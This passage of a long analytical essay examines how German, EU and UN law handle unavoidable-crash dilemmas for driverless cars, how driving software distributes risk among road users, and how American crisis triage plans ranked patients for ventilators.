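Lütge, who teaches business ethics at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), defended the distinction in the TUM interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. He said that a hijacked plane contains real people whom we can identify, whereas a programmer reduces casualties without knowing or classifying the victims in advance. He would also have software consider how badly people are hurt, so that a car would not kill one person to avoid grazing several. If a car is on a narrow road with a child ahead and a drop to one side, he said, programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should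 brake as hard as it can.

This reply justifies much of what an engineer does, such as choosing a following distance. It is less convincing in the case of the six people at the crossing. The programmer does not know who the person alone will be, but does know that the car's sensors will detect that person before the car swerves.

The Commission's report cites a chapter in *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* in which Hilgendorf (2017) had already addressed the problem. He imagines a misanthropic programmer whose software kills as many people as possible when it cannot avoid killing someone. If numbers made no moral difference, this software would be no worse than any other, but nearly everyone would condemn it. He also imagines a "Bavaria-friendly" algorithm that kills as few people as possible south of the river Main and as many as possible north of it. He concludes that software should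 keep deaths as low as possible.

However, Hilgendorf holds that killing an innocent person to save others is always unlawful, even if it saves 100,000 people. In his example, three badly injured people lie on the road and another person stands beside it. A driver who swerves into the person beside the road has no legal justification, because three lives do not outweigh one, though a court might excuse the driver personally. He calls his solution a gradation of wrongs, which implies that killing one person is wrong, but less wrong than killing three.

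I find this more coherent than the equal-risk argument, because it gives weight to numbers without relying on the claim that the victim would have agreed. But it leaves carmakers in an awkward position, since the best software they can install will sometimes do something unlawful. The Ethics Commission dealt with this by comparing such software to an airbag. A death caused by an airbag that inflates improperly remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to make the product safe.

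Other critics think Rule 9 is too strict. They argue that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take reasonable precautions to protect life, and that a state that forbids cars to steer towards fewer deaths leaves the larger group to die. Choosing at random would not solve this, because more people would still die over many crashes. These critics also think the hijacked airliner is a poor comparison, since shooting it down means deliberately killing its passengers, while a car's software usually compares chances of injury. That is a good reason not to apply the 2006 judgment to every swerve, but it is weaker in the rare case where the smaller group is almost certain to die.

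Rule 9's final sentence would probably have ruled out the policy that *Car and Driver* attributed to von Hugo, at least where a car saves its occupant by driving into a bystander. But the Ethics Commission also said that a driver has no duty to die for others, and that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. It never defined who counts as involved in creating the risks of mobility. The car's occupants obviously count, and someone sitting in a pavement café does not, but a cyclist or a pedestrian crossing the road could be classed either way.

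### The child and the man with the walking frame

The ban on using age is much clearer, and it conflicts directly with one of the strongest preferences on the Moral Machine. Asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person, Lütge told TUM that the car must not decide based on such characteristics. He said human dignity rules out programming a car to hit "the man with the walking frame" when in doubt.

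His point about unknown victims cannot explain why software may consider numbers but not age, since a rule to hit the older person doesn't identify anyone in advance either. The equal-risk argument explains the difference better, because an age rule would make people who are already old less safe in order to make younger people safer. Someone who is 80 when the rule takes effect would never have had its protection while young, so its supporters could not defend it to that person by replying that everyone benefits while young.

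The Moral Machine's results appeared more than a year after the report, so the Commission could not have considered them. Grunwald's reaction suggests that they would have made little difference to him. In Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, he said that neither games nor surveys can show which norms are ethically permissible. He argued that if they could, a poll after any serious crime would probably bring back the death penalty. Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law who was not on the Commission, said that human rights law does not allow states to turn discriminatory intuitions into legal rules.

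The preference may be weaker than it looks. Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which group would die and had no way to indicate that age should not matter. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) reported several studies with a revised format and concluded that the trolley-style choice had produced the apparent wish for unequal treatment. This objection applies less to the preference for saving more people, which does not require treating one person as worth less than another.

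Awad and colleagues warned that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child. They did not argue that governments must follow public opinion. Germany's parliament risked such a backlash in 2021, when it wrote the ban on weighing lives by personal features into law.

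## Which driving rules became law, 2017 to 2026

Since July 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz) has allowed driverless cars on public roads in officially approved operating areas. Section 1e(2) no. 2 governs crashes that such a car cannot avoid. The clause comes from a government bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). In the memorandum attached to the bill, the government said it wanted to take account of the Ethics Commission's main findings. The transport ministry then set out the conditions for approval in an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). Together, the Act and the ordinance made only part of Rule 9 binding.

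### What parliament kept

The clause requires every driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements. The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid damaging one thing or another, it must consider how important each is, with human life first. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not add any "further weighting" for personal characteristics.

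| Rule 9 (2017) | Road Traffic Act, section 1e(2) no. 2 (2021) | Approval ordinance (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| No distinction by personal features in an unavoidable accident | No further weighting by personal features when the car must endanger one life or another | Refers to the Act |
| No offsetting of victims | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm | The car must weigh the risks to everyone and everything affected |
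| People who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice the uninvolved | Not mentioned | Protecting people outside the car must not rank below protecting its occupants |

The largest change concerns offsetting. Rule 9 banned it and only tolerated programming that reduces injuries, whereas the Act requires harm reduction and omits the ban. If a skidding car must hit either three people or one, the Act's wording favours hitting the one. The word "further" fits this reading, because it suggests that a car may weigh lives in some way, such as by number, as long as it does not also weigh them by age or sex. However, the government wrote that any statutory rule on dilemmas must respect human dignity and the right to life. A lawyer could therefore cite the 2006 judgment on hijacked airliners and argue that the constitution bans offsetting even though the Act does not. No court appears to have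 ruled on this.

The Act kept Rule 9's ban on using personal features but narrowed it from any unavoidable accident to those that endanger lives. If a car must break either a young man's leg or an old man's, the literal wording does not prohibit it from choosing by age. Neither version covers ordinary driving, such as how much room a car gives a cyclist. The ban probably extends to features that Rule 9 doesn't list, such as skin colour, because the government gave the listed ones only as examples.

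The Act does mention uninvolved people elsewhere, in its rules on technical supervisors. Each car must have a supervisor, a person who can deactivate its self-driving function from outside and approve manoeuvres. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger road users or uninvolved people, the car must refuse it and put itself into a safe state, usually by stopping. This rule requires the car to overrule a person, whereas regulators more often want a person to be able to overrule the machine.

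### The memorandum and the hearing

The German government kept the clause general because it thought that nobody could settle individual dilemmas in advance and that any list of cases would have gaps. It preferred a framework for setting the parameters of a car's software. That is a sensible reason not to legislate for the children on the hillside road, but it does not explain the missing ban on offsetting, which is just as general as the ban on personal features. In its reasons for the clause, the government cited Rule 7 when it put human life first and repeated Rule 9's list of personal features, but it did not mention offsetting. Perhaps the drafters did not want to enact a ban whose limits had divided the Ethics Commission's members.

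Parliament's transport committee heard eight experts on 3 May 2021. One of them, Hessel, a lawyer who chaired the nonprofit Algoright, had already objected to the clause in writing. In *Stellungnahme als Sachverständiger zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2021), he argued that the clause did not adequately address the ethical problems and called for a much clearer rule, closer to the Ethics Commission's and to what the technology can do.

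Hessel also found the Ethics Commission's position on individual protection and total harm not quite consistent. He thought the emergency rules for human drivers could not apply to a car that can compare many options in a moment.

The committee transcript, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Redigiertes Wortprotokoll der 111. Sitzung* (2021), records a first round of questions about public transport, test catalogues, inspections, liability, data protection and hacking. Nobody asked about the dilemma clause. Hessel raised ethics without being asked, saying that the bill was suitable for trials but left the basic questions unanswered. Parliament enacted the three requirements as the government had drafted them.

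### What manufacturers must prove

A manufacturer applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, or KBA) for an operating permit. It must declare that the car meets the requirements and submit a safety concept, a hazard analysis and a catalogue of test scenarios. The KBA selects scenarios from this catalogue, and the car must also pass tests in real traffic. The tests must be able to show that the car is safer than vehicles with human drivers.

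The ordinance also requires the car to detect the people, animals and objects around it and predict how they will move, assuming that other vehicles cannot brake harder than 10 metres per second squared. To avoid a collision, the car must then weigh the risks to all of them in line with section 1e and brake or swerve accordingly.

The ordinance gives the highest priority to the safety of road users, uninvolved people and occupants alike, which does not settle conflicts between them. But it is stricter than the Act on one point. If a car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not rank the protection of the people outside below that of the occupants. This rules out the policy that *Car and Driver* attributed to von Hugo of Mercedes-Benz. The requirement is still weaker than Rule 9, because it puts the two groups on an equal footing and does not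 forbid sacrificing the uninvolved. It also gives no guidance when everyone in danger is outside the car.

The KBA would probably struggle to detect a breach of the ban on weighing lives by personal features. In test drives, it would have to stage many unavoidable crashes that differed only in one feature, such as the apparent age of the dummies. For cars already on the market, it can demand access to the software and algorithms, which might reveal an explicit weight for age, but an implicit tradeoff would be harder to find. The bill listed 13 categories of data for the car's keeper to store, including position, speed and acceleration, but did not expressly include whom the sensors detected or which manoeuvres the software rejected.

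The government said that where the KBA could not yet check a technical requirement, the manufacturer's declaration would be enough for a transitional period. Hessel wanted certification by independent third parties. The KBA can exempt test vehicles from section 1e, which contains the ban on personal features.

The rule has legal force, because the KBA must revoke a permit if the cars no longer comply with section 1e(2). But no refusal or revocation on this ground appears to have become public. Parliament last amended the ordinance by a law of 12 May 2026, which kept both the reference to section 1e and the rule on occupants.

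The ordinance also sets conditions on risk in general. The KBA may grant a permit only if the car's operation endangers nobody's life, a condition no car could meet literally. The authority that approves an operating area applies an easier standard, under which the car must not endanger people considerably more than ordinary local traffic does.

### The European version

Manufacturers can also seek approval for the whole EU under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. Its technical annex contains close equivalents of the two German rules. If a car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, its software may not weight people by personal characteristics. Protecting people outside the car may not rank below protecting those inside. Like the German law, the annex includes these parts of Rule 9 but not its ban on offsetting.

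The regulation covers only vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Until 2026, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible, but only for valet parking, where cars move very slowly and are unlikely to face a choice between lives. It did not change the technical annex that contains the dilemma rules.

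### From dilemmas to unreasonable risk

American regulators briefly addressed ethical dilemmas in driving software, then dropped the subject. In September 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked companies to report voluntarily on 15 areas, including ethical considerations. The agency said that software might have to endanger one person to protect another. It wanted companies to develop such software openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. A year later, under a new administration, it issued guidance that covered 12 areas and omitted ethics, which it left to further discussion and research.

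Regulators now use a standard from engineering instead. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics that the German ordinance also cites, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under its definition, a risk is unreasonable if it is judged unacceptable in the circumstances according to society's moral ideas.

The 2022 EU regulation replaced this appeal to morality with a comparison to manual driving. It treats a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. The European Commission requires manufacturers to document that their system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, including risks from faults, bad weather and foreseeable misuse.

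An overall comparison doesn't show how the risk is divided. In the imaginary country of passengers and pedestrians, program B would pass the test because it cuts total deaths, even though it makes pedestrians less safe. A program that cut each passenger's risk from 40 units to 5 and raised each pedestrian's from 20 to 50 would also pass, because 55 people would die instead of 60. The EU's rule on occupants might block such a program.

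In 2020, an expert group advised the European Commission that it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. The group considered the car's behaviour in such a crash ethical if it followed from how the car distributed risk at all times, and if that distribution aimed to make roads safer and protect different kinds of road user more equally. This would have made the distribution of risk part of the safety standard. The definition of unreasonable risk that the Commission adopted in 2022 does not mention equality.

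The same engineering standard now underlies the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles, UN Regulation No. 185 and a companion global technical regulation. The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted both on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) told governments on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties objected within six months (by the end of January 2027).

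According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, the draft's central principle is that an automated system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This appears to be a higher standard than the EU's, which uses manually driven vehicles as the benchmark, including those with drunk or distracted drivers.

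The UN rules require manufacturers to present a safety case. They set no single performance threshold, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the safety case as claims with arguments and supporting evidence, which an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews. A manufacturer might claim that its car yields safely at crossings, argue that it has covered the relevant situations, and support this with simulations and test drives.

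This leaves manufacturers a good deal of freedom. A proposed change to UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver would do, without presuming any approach to be better than another. One company might measure its cars against crash statistics while another uses a model of an attentive driver's reaction time.

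Dilemmas fit badly into this framework, as a proposal by the engineering society SAE shows. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was one. Choosing a victim by age is as severe as a fault can be, but if the situation arises once in a billion kilometres, it adds almost nothing to the total risk. Rule 9 would forbid the choice even if it happened only once.

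The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. In July 2025, China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for research on automated driving, which advise developers but do not set conditions for approval. China based its national regulation on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs.

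The United States has not taken up ethical choices again. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked for views on the draft UN technical regulation to help form the government's position. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) sent the UN working group a list of potential chapters, including roadworks, accessible design, the safety case and compliance with the laws of different jurisdictions, but none on ethical choices.

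Regulators have good reasons to prefer the new standard. Most fatal crashes involve no dilemma, so a rule about avoiding crashes will probably save many more lives than a rule about choosing victims. The standard is also easier to agree on, because governments that disagree about whom a car should spare can still agree that it should crash less often than a careful human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists preventing fragmented national approaches among the regulation's benefits.

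Showing that a car is safer for each group of road users takes much more evidence than showing that it is safer overall. Suppose careful human drivers cause one death per 100 million kilometres. A fleet that was only as safe would have about a 5% chance of covering 300 million kilometres without killing anyone (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), so a clean record over that distance is fairly strong evidence that the fleet is safer. If one victim in six is a cyclist, equally strong evidence about cyclists would take 1.8 billion kilometres without a cyclist's death. A regulator could approve a car on its overall record long before anyone knew whether it had made cycling more dangerous.

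## How driving software divides risk among road users

By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company's figures imply that about three of their crashes killed or seriously injured someone. Even if all three had forced the software to choose a victim, which is unlikely, that would be one dilemma about every 90 million miles. But the cars adjusted their speed and position several times a second, and each adjustment could make some people slightly safer and others slightly less safe. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that the trolley problem distracts people from how automated cars work and from the ethical questions they actually raise.

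### Between a cyclist and a lorry

Suppose a car with one passenger passes between a cyclist on its right and a lorry on its left. A collision with the cyclist kills the cyclist 30% of the time and never hurts the passenger. A collision with the lorry kills the passenger 5% of the time and never hurts the lorry driver. These invented figures cover 100 million such passes:

| | Close to the cyclist | In the middle | Close to the lorry |
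|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the cyclist | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Collisions with the lorry | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Cyclists killed | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Passengers killed | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| All deaths | 31 | 14 | 11 |

When a car is between a lorry and a cyclist, keeping to the middle causes the fewest collisions, keeping nearer the lorry causes the fewest deaths, and keeping nearer the cyclist is safest for the passenger. An engineer told only to make the car safe could defend any of these positions.

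Moving cars from the middle towards the lorry saves six cyclists but kills three more passengers. By the exchange-rate formula, a carmaker that keeps its cars in the middle counts a passenger's risk at least twice as heavily as a cyclist's. The carmaker may never have intended this, because the middle looks neutral and minimizes collisions.

If the car is empty, driving close to the lorry puts no occupant at risk, so the best position depends on whether anyone is on board. This matters for robotaxis, which sometimes carry no one. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, and the car was empty in 31 of them.

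The car could also brake and wait behind the cyclist, but braking shifts some risk to whoever is following. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

### The statistical trolley problem

Each time a car drives down the middle, the cyclist's chance of dying is about one in eight million, which few people would call a dilemma. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, proposed looking at the whole fleet instead. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, explain that these "statistical trolleys" arise because some crashes become unavoidable if the same situation occurs a million times.

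A fleet that made the pass once every three miles would reach 100 million passes after 300 million miles, slightly more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. By then, choosing the lorry side over the middle would have led to six fewer cyclist deaths and three more passenger deaths, much the same result as diverting the trolley. The engineers would not know in advance who would die, and they might not notice the effect afterwards, because a fleet that kills 12 cyclists on average could easily kill 8 or 16 by chance.

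The Ethics Commission's equal-risk argument doesn't determine which of the three positions a carmaker should pick. If human drivers kill more cyclists and more passengers than would die under any of the three, both groups are safer whichever one the carmaker picks.

Krügel and Uhl asked a representative sample of Germans to position a self-driving car between two other road users, moving it sideways in 99 small steps. The closer the car came to one of them, the more likely a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The analysis covers the 1,807 of 4,104 participants who answered both control questions correctly.

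On average, participants left more room for the vehicle with more people in it, even though this made a collision more likely overall. The effect was modest: with five people on one side and one on the other, they moved the car about nine steps further than when the numbers were equal. Imagining themselves inside the car made no significant difference, whereas earlier surveys about certain death had found that people wanted a car that protected them no matter what happened to others. Participants may have been more generous in a survey than they would be when buying a car.

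Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving software on such judgments to build consensus. Software that followed their participants' judgments would drive closer to a lone cyclist the more people there were in the car on its other side. People who often cycle alone might reasonably object to this.

### A planner that counts other people's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, of the Technical University of Munich, wrote software that divides risk according to stated principles. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* follows four steps and repeats them a moment later.

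It begins by generating many possible paths and calculating the risk that each one poses to every road user the car has detected. Risk is again probability times harm, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability of a collision comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm depends largely on how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed:

change in A's speed = (B's mass ÷ combined mass) × relative speed

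If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist and bicycle that together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by 94% of the relative speed and the car's by 6%. If the same car hits a 15-tonne lorry, the car's speed changes by 91% of the relative speed. Formulas based on American crash reports convert the change in speed into a probability of serious injury, with a separate formula for people outside vehicles.

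The researchers deliberately left age, sex and other personal features out of the harm estimate. But older people are more likely to die from the same impact, so the planner underestimates the danger to them and may leave them less room than they need.

In the second step, the planner sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether their risk exceeds the maximum acceptable level. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car stays behind the cyclist. It may take a path above the limit only when it has no better option.

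The planner then scores the paths in the best available level. It normally considers risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, but if no path is fully valid, it considers only risk. The risk score combines four principles:

- The Bayes principle counts the average risk across all road users.
- The equality principle counts the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- The maximin principle counts the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
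- The responsibility principle subtracts part of the risk to people who helped to create the danger.

Each principle has a weight, although responsibility shares the weight of the Bayes principle:

risk score = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average difference + w₃ × greatest harm − w₁ × responsibility discount

Finally, the car follows the path with the lowest score.

In the lorry example, the Bayes and equality principles both favour driving close to the lorry. The maximin principle ranks the three positions equally, because hitting the cyclist would be equally harmful from any of them, but it would favour driving more slowly.

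Combining the principles can also lead the planner to choose a path that is worse for everyone. Suppose that steering left gives the cyclist a risk of 12 units and the passenger 2, while steering right gives each of them 15. The average risk is 7 on the left and 15 on the right, and the difference is 10 on the left and 0 on the right. If the weights are equal, as they were in the researchers' tests, and the other terms are the same, the left scores 17 and the right 15. The planner chooses the lower score, so it would steer right, which increases the risk to both people. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With two road users, giving equality no more than half the weight of average risk avoids the problem.

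The responsibility principle gives less weight to the safety of people who break traffic rules and, to a small extent, of everyone in a motor vehicle. The researchers concede that a pedestrian who runs into the road might be careless or might be fleeing for his life. Children run into the road too, so the principle could reduce the weight given to their safety more often, even though the software ignores age.

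In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the researchers compared this ethical planner with a selfish one and a standard one that ignored risk. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and others were artificial and deliberately dangerous. The researchers examined the 100 highest risks for each group and found that taking risk into account made everyone safer. The ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one did, and the car's own risk was similar under both.

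In the simulated crashes, however, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers attributed this to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They did not test the responsibility principle because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

They also did not recommend particular weights or a risk limit. They wanted these set by social consensus, perhaps with some choice for individual users. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book is reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, also think the public has to decide whom self-driving cars save.

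### The pedestrians that detectors miss

A planner can protect only the people the car has detected. If the car fails to detect a child, the child's risk does not enter the calculation, however fair the weights are.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that detection software performed clearly worse on children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, repeated the comparison with newer software, running eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. Two people labelled the pedestrians by apparent age and gender, and one collection already had labels for skin tone.

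| Comparison | Labels | Average gap in the share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 20,115 | 20.14 percentage points |
| Women and men | 16,070 | 1.19 percentage points |
| Darker and lighter skin | 3,513 | 0.44 percentage points |

The revised study still reports a gap for children, but its result for skin tone is a substantial correction to the first version, which received wide press coverage in 2023 and reported a gap of 7.52 points. An earlier study by Wilson and colleagues had also raised concerns about skin tone, but Li and colleagues point out that it used one collection of images and two general-purpose detectors. The evidence of a large gap by skin tone is now weak, though this is the least certain of the three comparisons because it relies on fewer labels.

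The averages also hide a gap at night, when the detectors missed women significantly more often than men. Better lighting sometimes made the detectors both more accurate and fairer, so engineers do not always have to give up accuracy for fairness.

These findings don't measure how often real cars hit children. Li and colleagues tested research software on single camera images, whereas robotaxis usually combine cameras, radar and laser sensors. Robotaxis also have many chances to detect someone approaching, so software that misses a pedestrian in one image may detect them in the next. Even so, a detector that recognizes children later leaves the car less time to brake for them.

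This disparity would probably not breach Germany's statutory ban on weighting by personal features, because nobody has assigned children a lower weight. A crude version of the ban could even make the disparity harder to fix, because Li and colleagues had to label people by age to find it, and engineers will probably need similar labels to eliminate it.

### Driving models with no rule to read

Geisslinger's planner uses separate parts to detect road users, predict their movements and score paths. An inspector can therefore check it for a forbidden weight, such as one based on age, by reading the scoring formula and its inputs. But detection and prediction rely on neural networks, so even here the inspector can read only part of the system.

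End-to-end driving models, which Tesla and Wayve have promoted, contain much less that a person can read. A single neural network turns camera images into a path or steering commands. Developers train it largely on recordings of human driving, adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its output resembles what good drivers did. No individual number represents a cyclist's safety or a pedestrian's age.

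Developers can't delete a forbidden input such as age either, because the network takes in the whole image. A pedestrian's height, gait and clothing give clues to age, and the network needs some of the same information to predict where the person will walk. If the drivers in the training recordings gave some people more room than others, the network may have learned to do so too.

Inspectors could look for age inside the network by training a second model to predict it from the network's internal activity. Success would show that the information is there, but not that it affects the driving. A more direct test is to simulate the same street many times, change only the pedestrian's apparent age and measure how much room the car leaves. If the clearance typically varies by 20 cm from one pass to the next, detecting an average difference of 2 cm would take about 1,600 passes for each age group,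 at the usual statistical standards. That many passes are easy to run in simulation, but inspectors would have to repeat the test for other features, speeds and road layouts. They would also need to be confident that the network responds to simulated people as it does to real ones.

Developers can add a separate safety check that rejects dangerous paths. Inspectors could read its rules, but the network would still choose among the paths that passed.

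### What Waymo's crashes reveal

Crash records offer a way to judge a fleet without examining its software. Waymo publishes figures by type of crash, using a method its researchers described in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The table shows Waymo's injury crashes up to June 2026 beside two estimates of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. The last column gives Teoh and colleagues' rates for human drivers multiplied by Waymo's mileage.

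| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, Waymo's estimate | Human drivers, at Teoh and colleagues' rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 23 |
| A cyclist | 9 | 65 | 14 |
| A motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 14 |

The estimates differ so much because Waymo adjusts for injury crashes that drivers never report and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from whole urban areas and made neither adjustment. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27.

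The last column probably makes Waymo look worse than it is, because its cars often drive in dense areas with many cyclists and its own count includes minor injuries that police might never hear about. Waymo still does better than human drivers, although the difference between 9 and 14 cyclist crashes could be due to chance.

Teoh and colleagues' comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles through 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers. It had three crashes with cyclists, when human drivers would have had about 2.5. With so few cyclist crashes, Waymo's true rate for them could be anywhere from 62% lower than that of human drivers to more than three times as high.

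Together, the figures are good evidence that Waymo has not made its passengers safer by making pedestrians less safe than they are around human drivers. The same is probably true for cyclists. It is unclear whether pedestrians have gained more than cyclists or motorcyclists, because the differences between seven, eight and nine crashes are too small to mean much.

The figures are much less useful for comparing passengers with the people outside. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, so a crash with a cyclist counts the same whether it injured the cyclist or the passenger. The company does not publish a separate death rate, because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. It also does not break down results by age, which would help show whether the detection gap for children matters on the road. In 2026, federal investigators began examining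 a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries, but one crash is not enough evidence to tell.

A fleet can also have a good crash record while positioning its cars poorly in the lane. If human drivers killed 100 cyclists in 100 million passes between a cyclist and a lorry, and a fleet that drove close to the cyclist killed 30 in the same number of passes, its owner could truthfully report a 70% improvement, even if driving close to the lorry would have reduced the deaths to 6. To discover this, a regulator would need to know how fast the cars pass each kind of road user and how much room they leave, which the cars' sensors can measure.

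## American crisis triage plans and discrimination law, 2020 to 2026

In spring 2020, many American states and hospitals wrote or revised crisis standards of care, the official plans for rationing treatment when a disaster or epidemic exceeds hospital capacity. They published their rankings of patients before they needed them, whereas it is hard to find out how driving software ranks people. Because the plans made their tradeoffs explicit, disability-rights groups could read them and complain before any hospital had refused someone a ventilator.

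### Scoring two patients

White and Lo (2020), in *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency*, set out a model policy that many hospitals took up. It gives each patient a priority score from 1 to 8, and those with the lowest scores get treatment first. The score is the sum of two sets of points:

| Points | SOFA score (organ failure) | Long-term conditions |
|---|---|---|
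| 0 | | No serious condition |
| 1 | Below 6 | |
| 2 | 6 to 8 | Major conditions that substantially reduce long-term survival |
| 3 | 9 to 11 | |
| 4 | 12 or more | Conditions likely to cause death within a year |

Suppose two patients need the last ventilator. Anna is 70, has no serious long-term condition and has a SOFA score of 10, which gives her 3 points. Ben is 45 and has a SOFA score of 7, which gives him 2 points, but his moderately severe chronic lung disease adds another 2. Anna gets the ventilator because her total is lower, 3 points to Ben's 4, although under the policy Ben's SOFA score indicates a better chance of leaving hospital alive.

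Ben loses because White and Lo wanted to save years of life as well as lives, but their points do this crudely. Ben might have 20 years left and Anna 15, but a healthy 70-year-old gets no points for having fewer years left.

The policy does use age to break ties, favouring the patient in the younger of four age bands (12 to 40, 41 to 60, 61 to 75, and over 75). If Anna's SOFA score had been 12, she and Ben would both have had 4 points, and Ben would have got the ventilator.

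Age mattered much more in hospitals that chose the policy's simpler option, which sorts scores into three colour-coded groups. Everyone with 1 to 3 points is in the top group and counts as tied, and age breaks the tie before the raw score does. A 60-year-old with a SOFA score of 11 would go ahead of a 61-year-old with a SOFA score of 2, even though the 61-year-old has a much better chance of surviving.

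The policy also allows ex-post triage, which means withdrawing treatment from one patient to give it to another. Each patient gets a trial period on the ventilator. If the patient deteriorates substantially and others are waiting, a triage officer who is not treating the patient can order the ventilator removed. The family can appeal to a review committee, but not on the ground that the scoring system itself is wrong. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* found that, as of May 2020, 22 of 26 state protocols discussed withdrawing ventilators. Germany's parliament banned ex-post triage in 2022.

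States that used similar scores set different cutoffs. The North Carolina Healthcare Association's *North Carolina Protocol for Allocating Scarce Inpatient Critical Care Resources* (2020) used the same 1 to 8 scale. Massachusetts did too, but it placed patients with a total of 3 in the intermediate group, according to *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*.

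### Life-years and disability rights

White and Lo considered their policy better than plans that excluded whole groups, such as people with severe heart failure or severe cognitive impairment. In *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds* (2020), they objected that such plans applied a test of long-term prognosis to some diagnoses and not others. They also thought people would take exclusion to mean that their lives were not worth saving. Under a scoring system, everyone remains eligible, and how far down the list a hospital can go depends on the number of free ventilators.

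White and Lo began their case for counting years with the intuition that someone who stands to lose 40 years should come before someone whose chronic illness will probably be fatal within a few years. American rules for lung transplants already considered expected survival after the operation. White and Lo defended the age tie-breaker separately, arguing that younger people have had the least opportunity to live through life's stages.

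Suppose a hospital has 100 ventilators and must give them all to one of two groups of 100 patients. In the first group, 60 patients would survive and live 30 more years on average. In the second, 70 would survive and live 3 more years on average. Choosing the second group saves ten more lives, but choosing the first saves 1,800 years of life instead of 210.

Disability-rights groups reply that nobody can supply such figures reliably in an emergency. Ennis, Riggan and colleagues (2023), in *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity*, cite studies showing that doctors predict survival poorly even within their own specialty. They also note that one common cutoff for cystic fibrosis seems to be based on survival data from the 1970s and 1980s, so a triage officer who used it would be judging today's patients by the survival rates of those decades.

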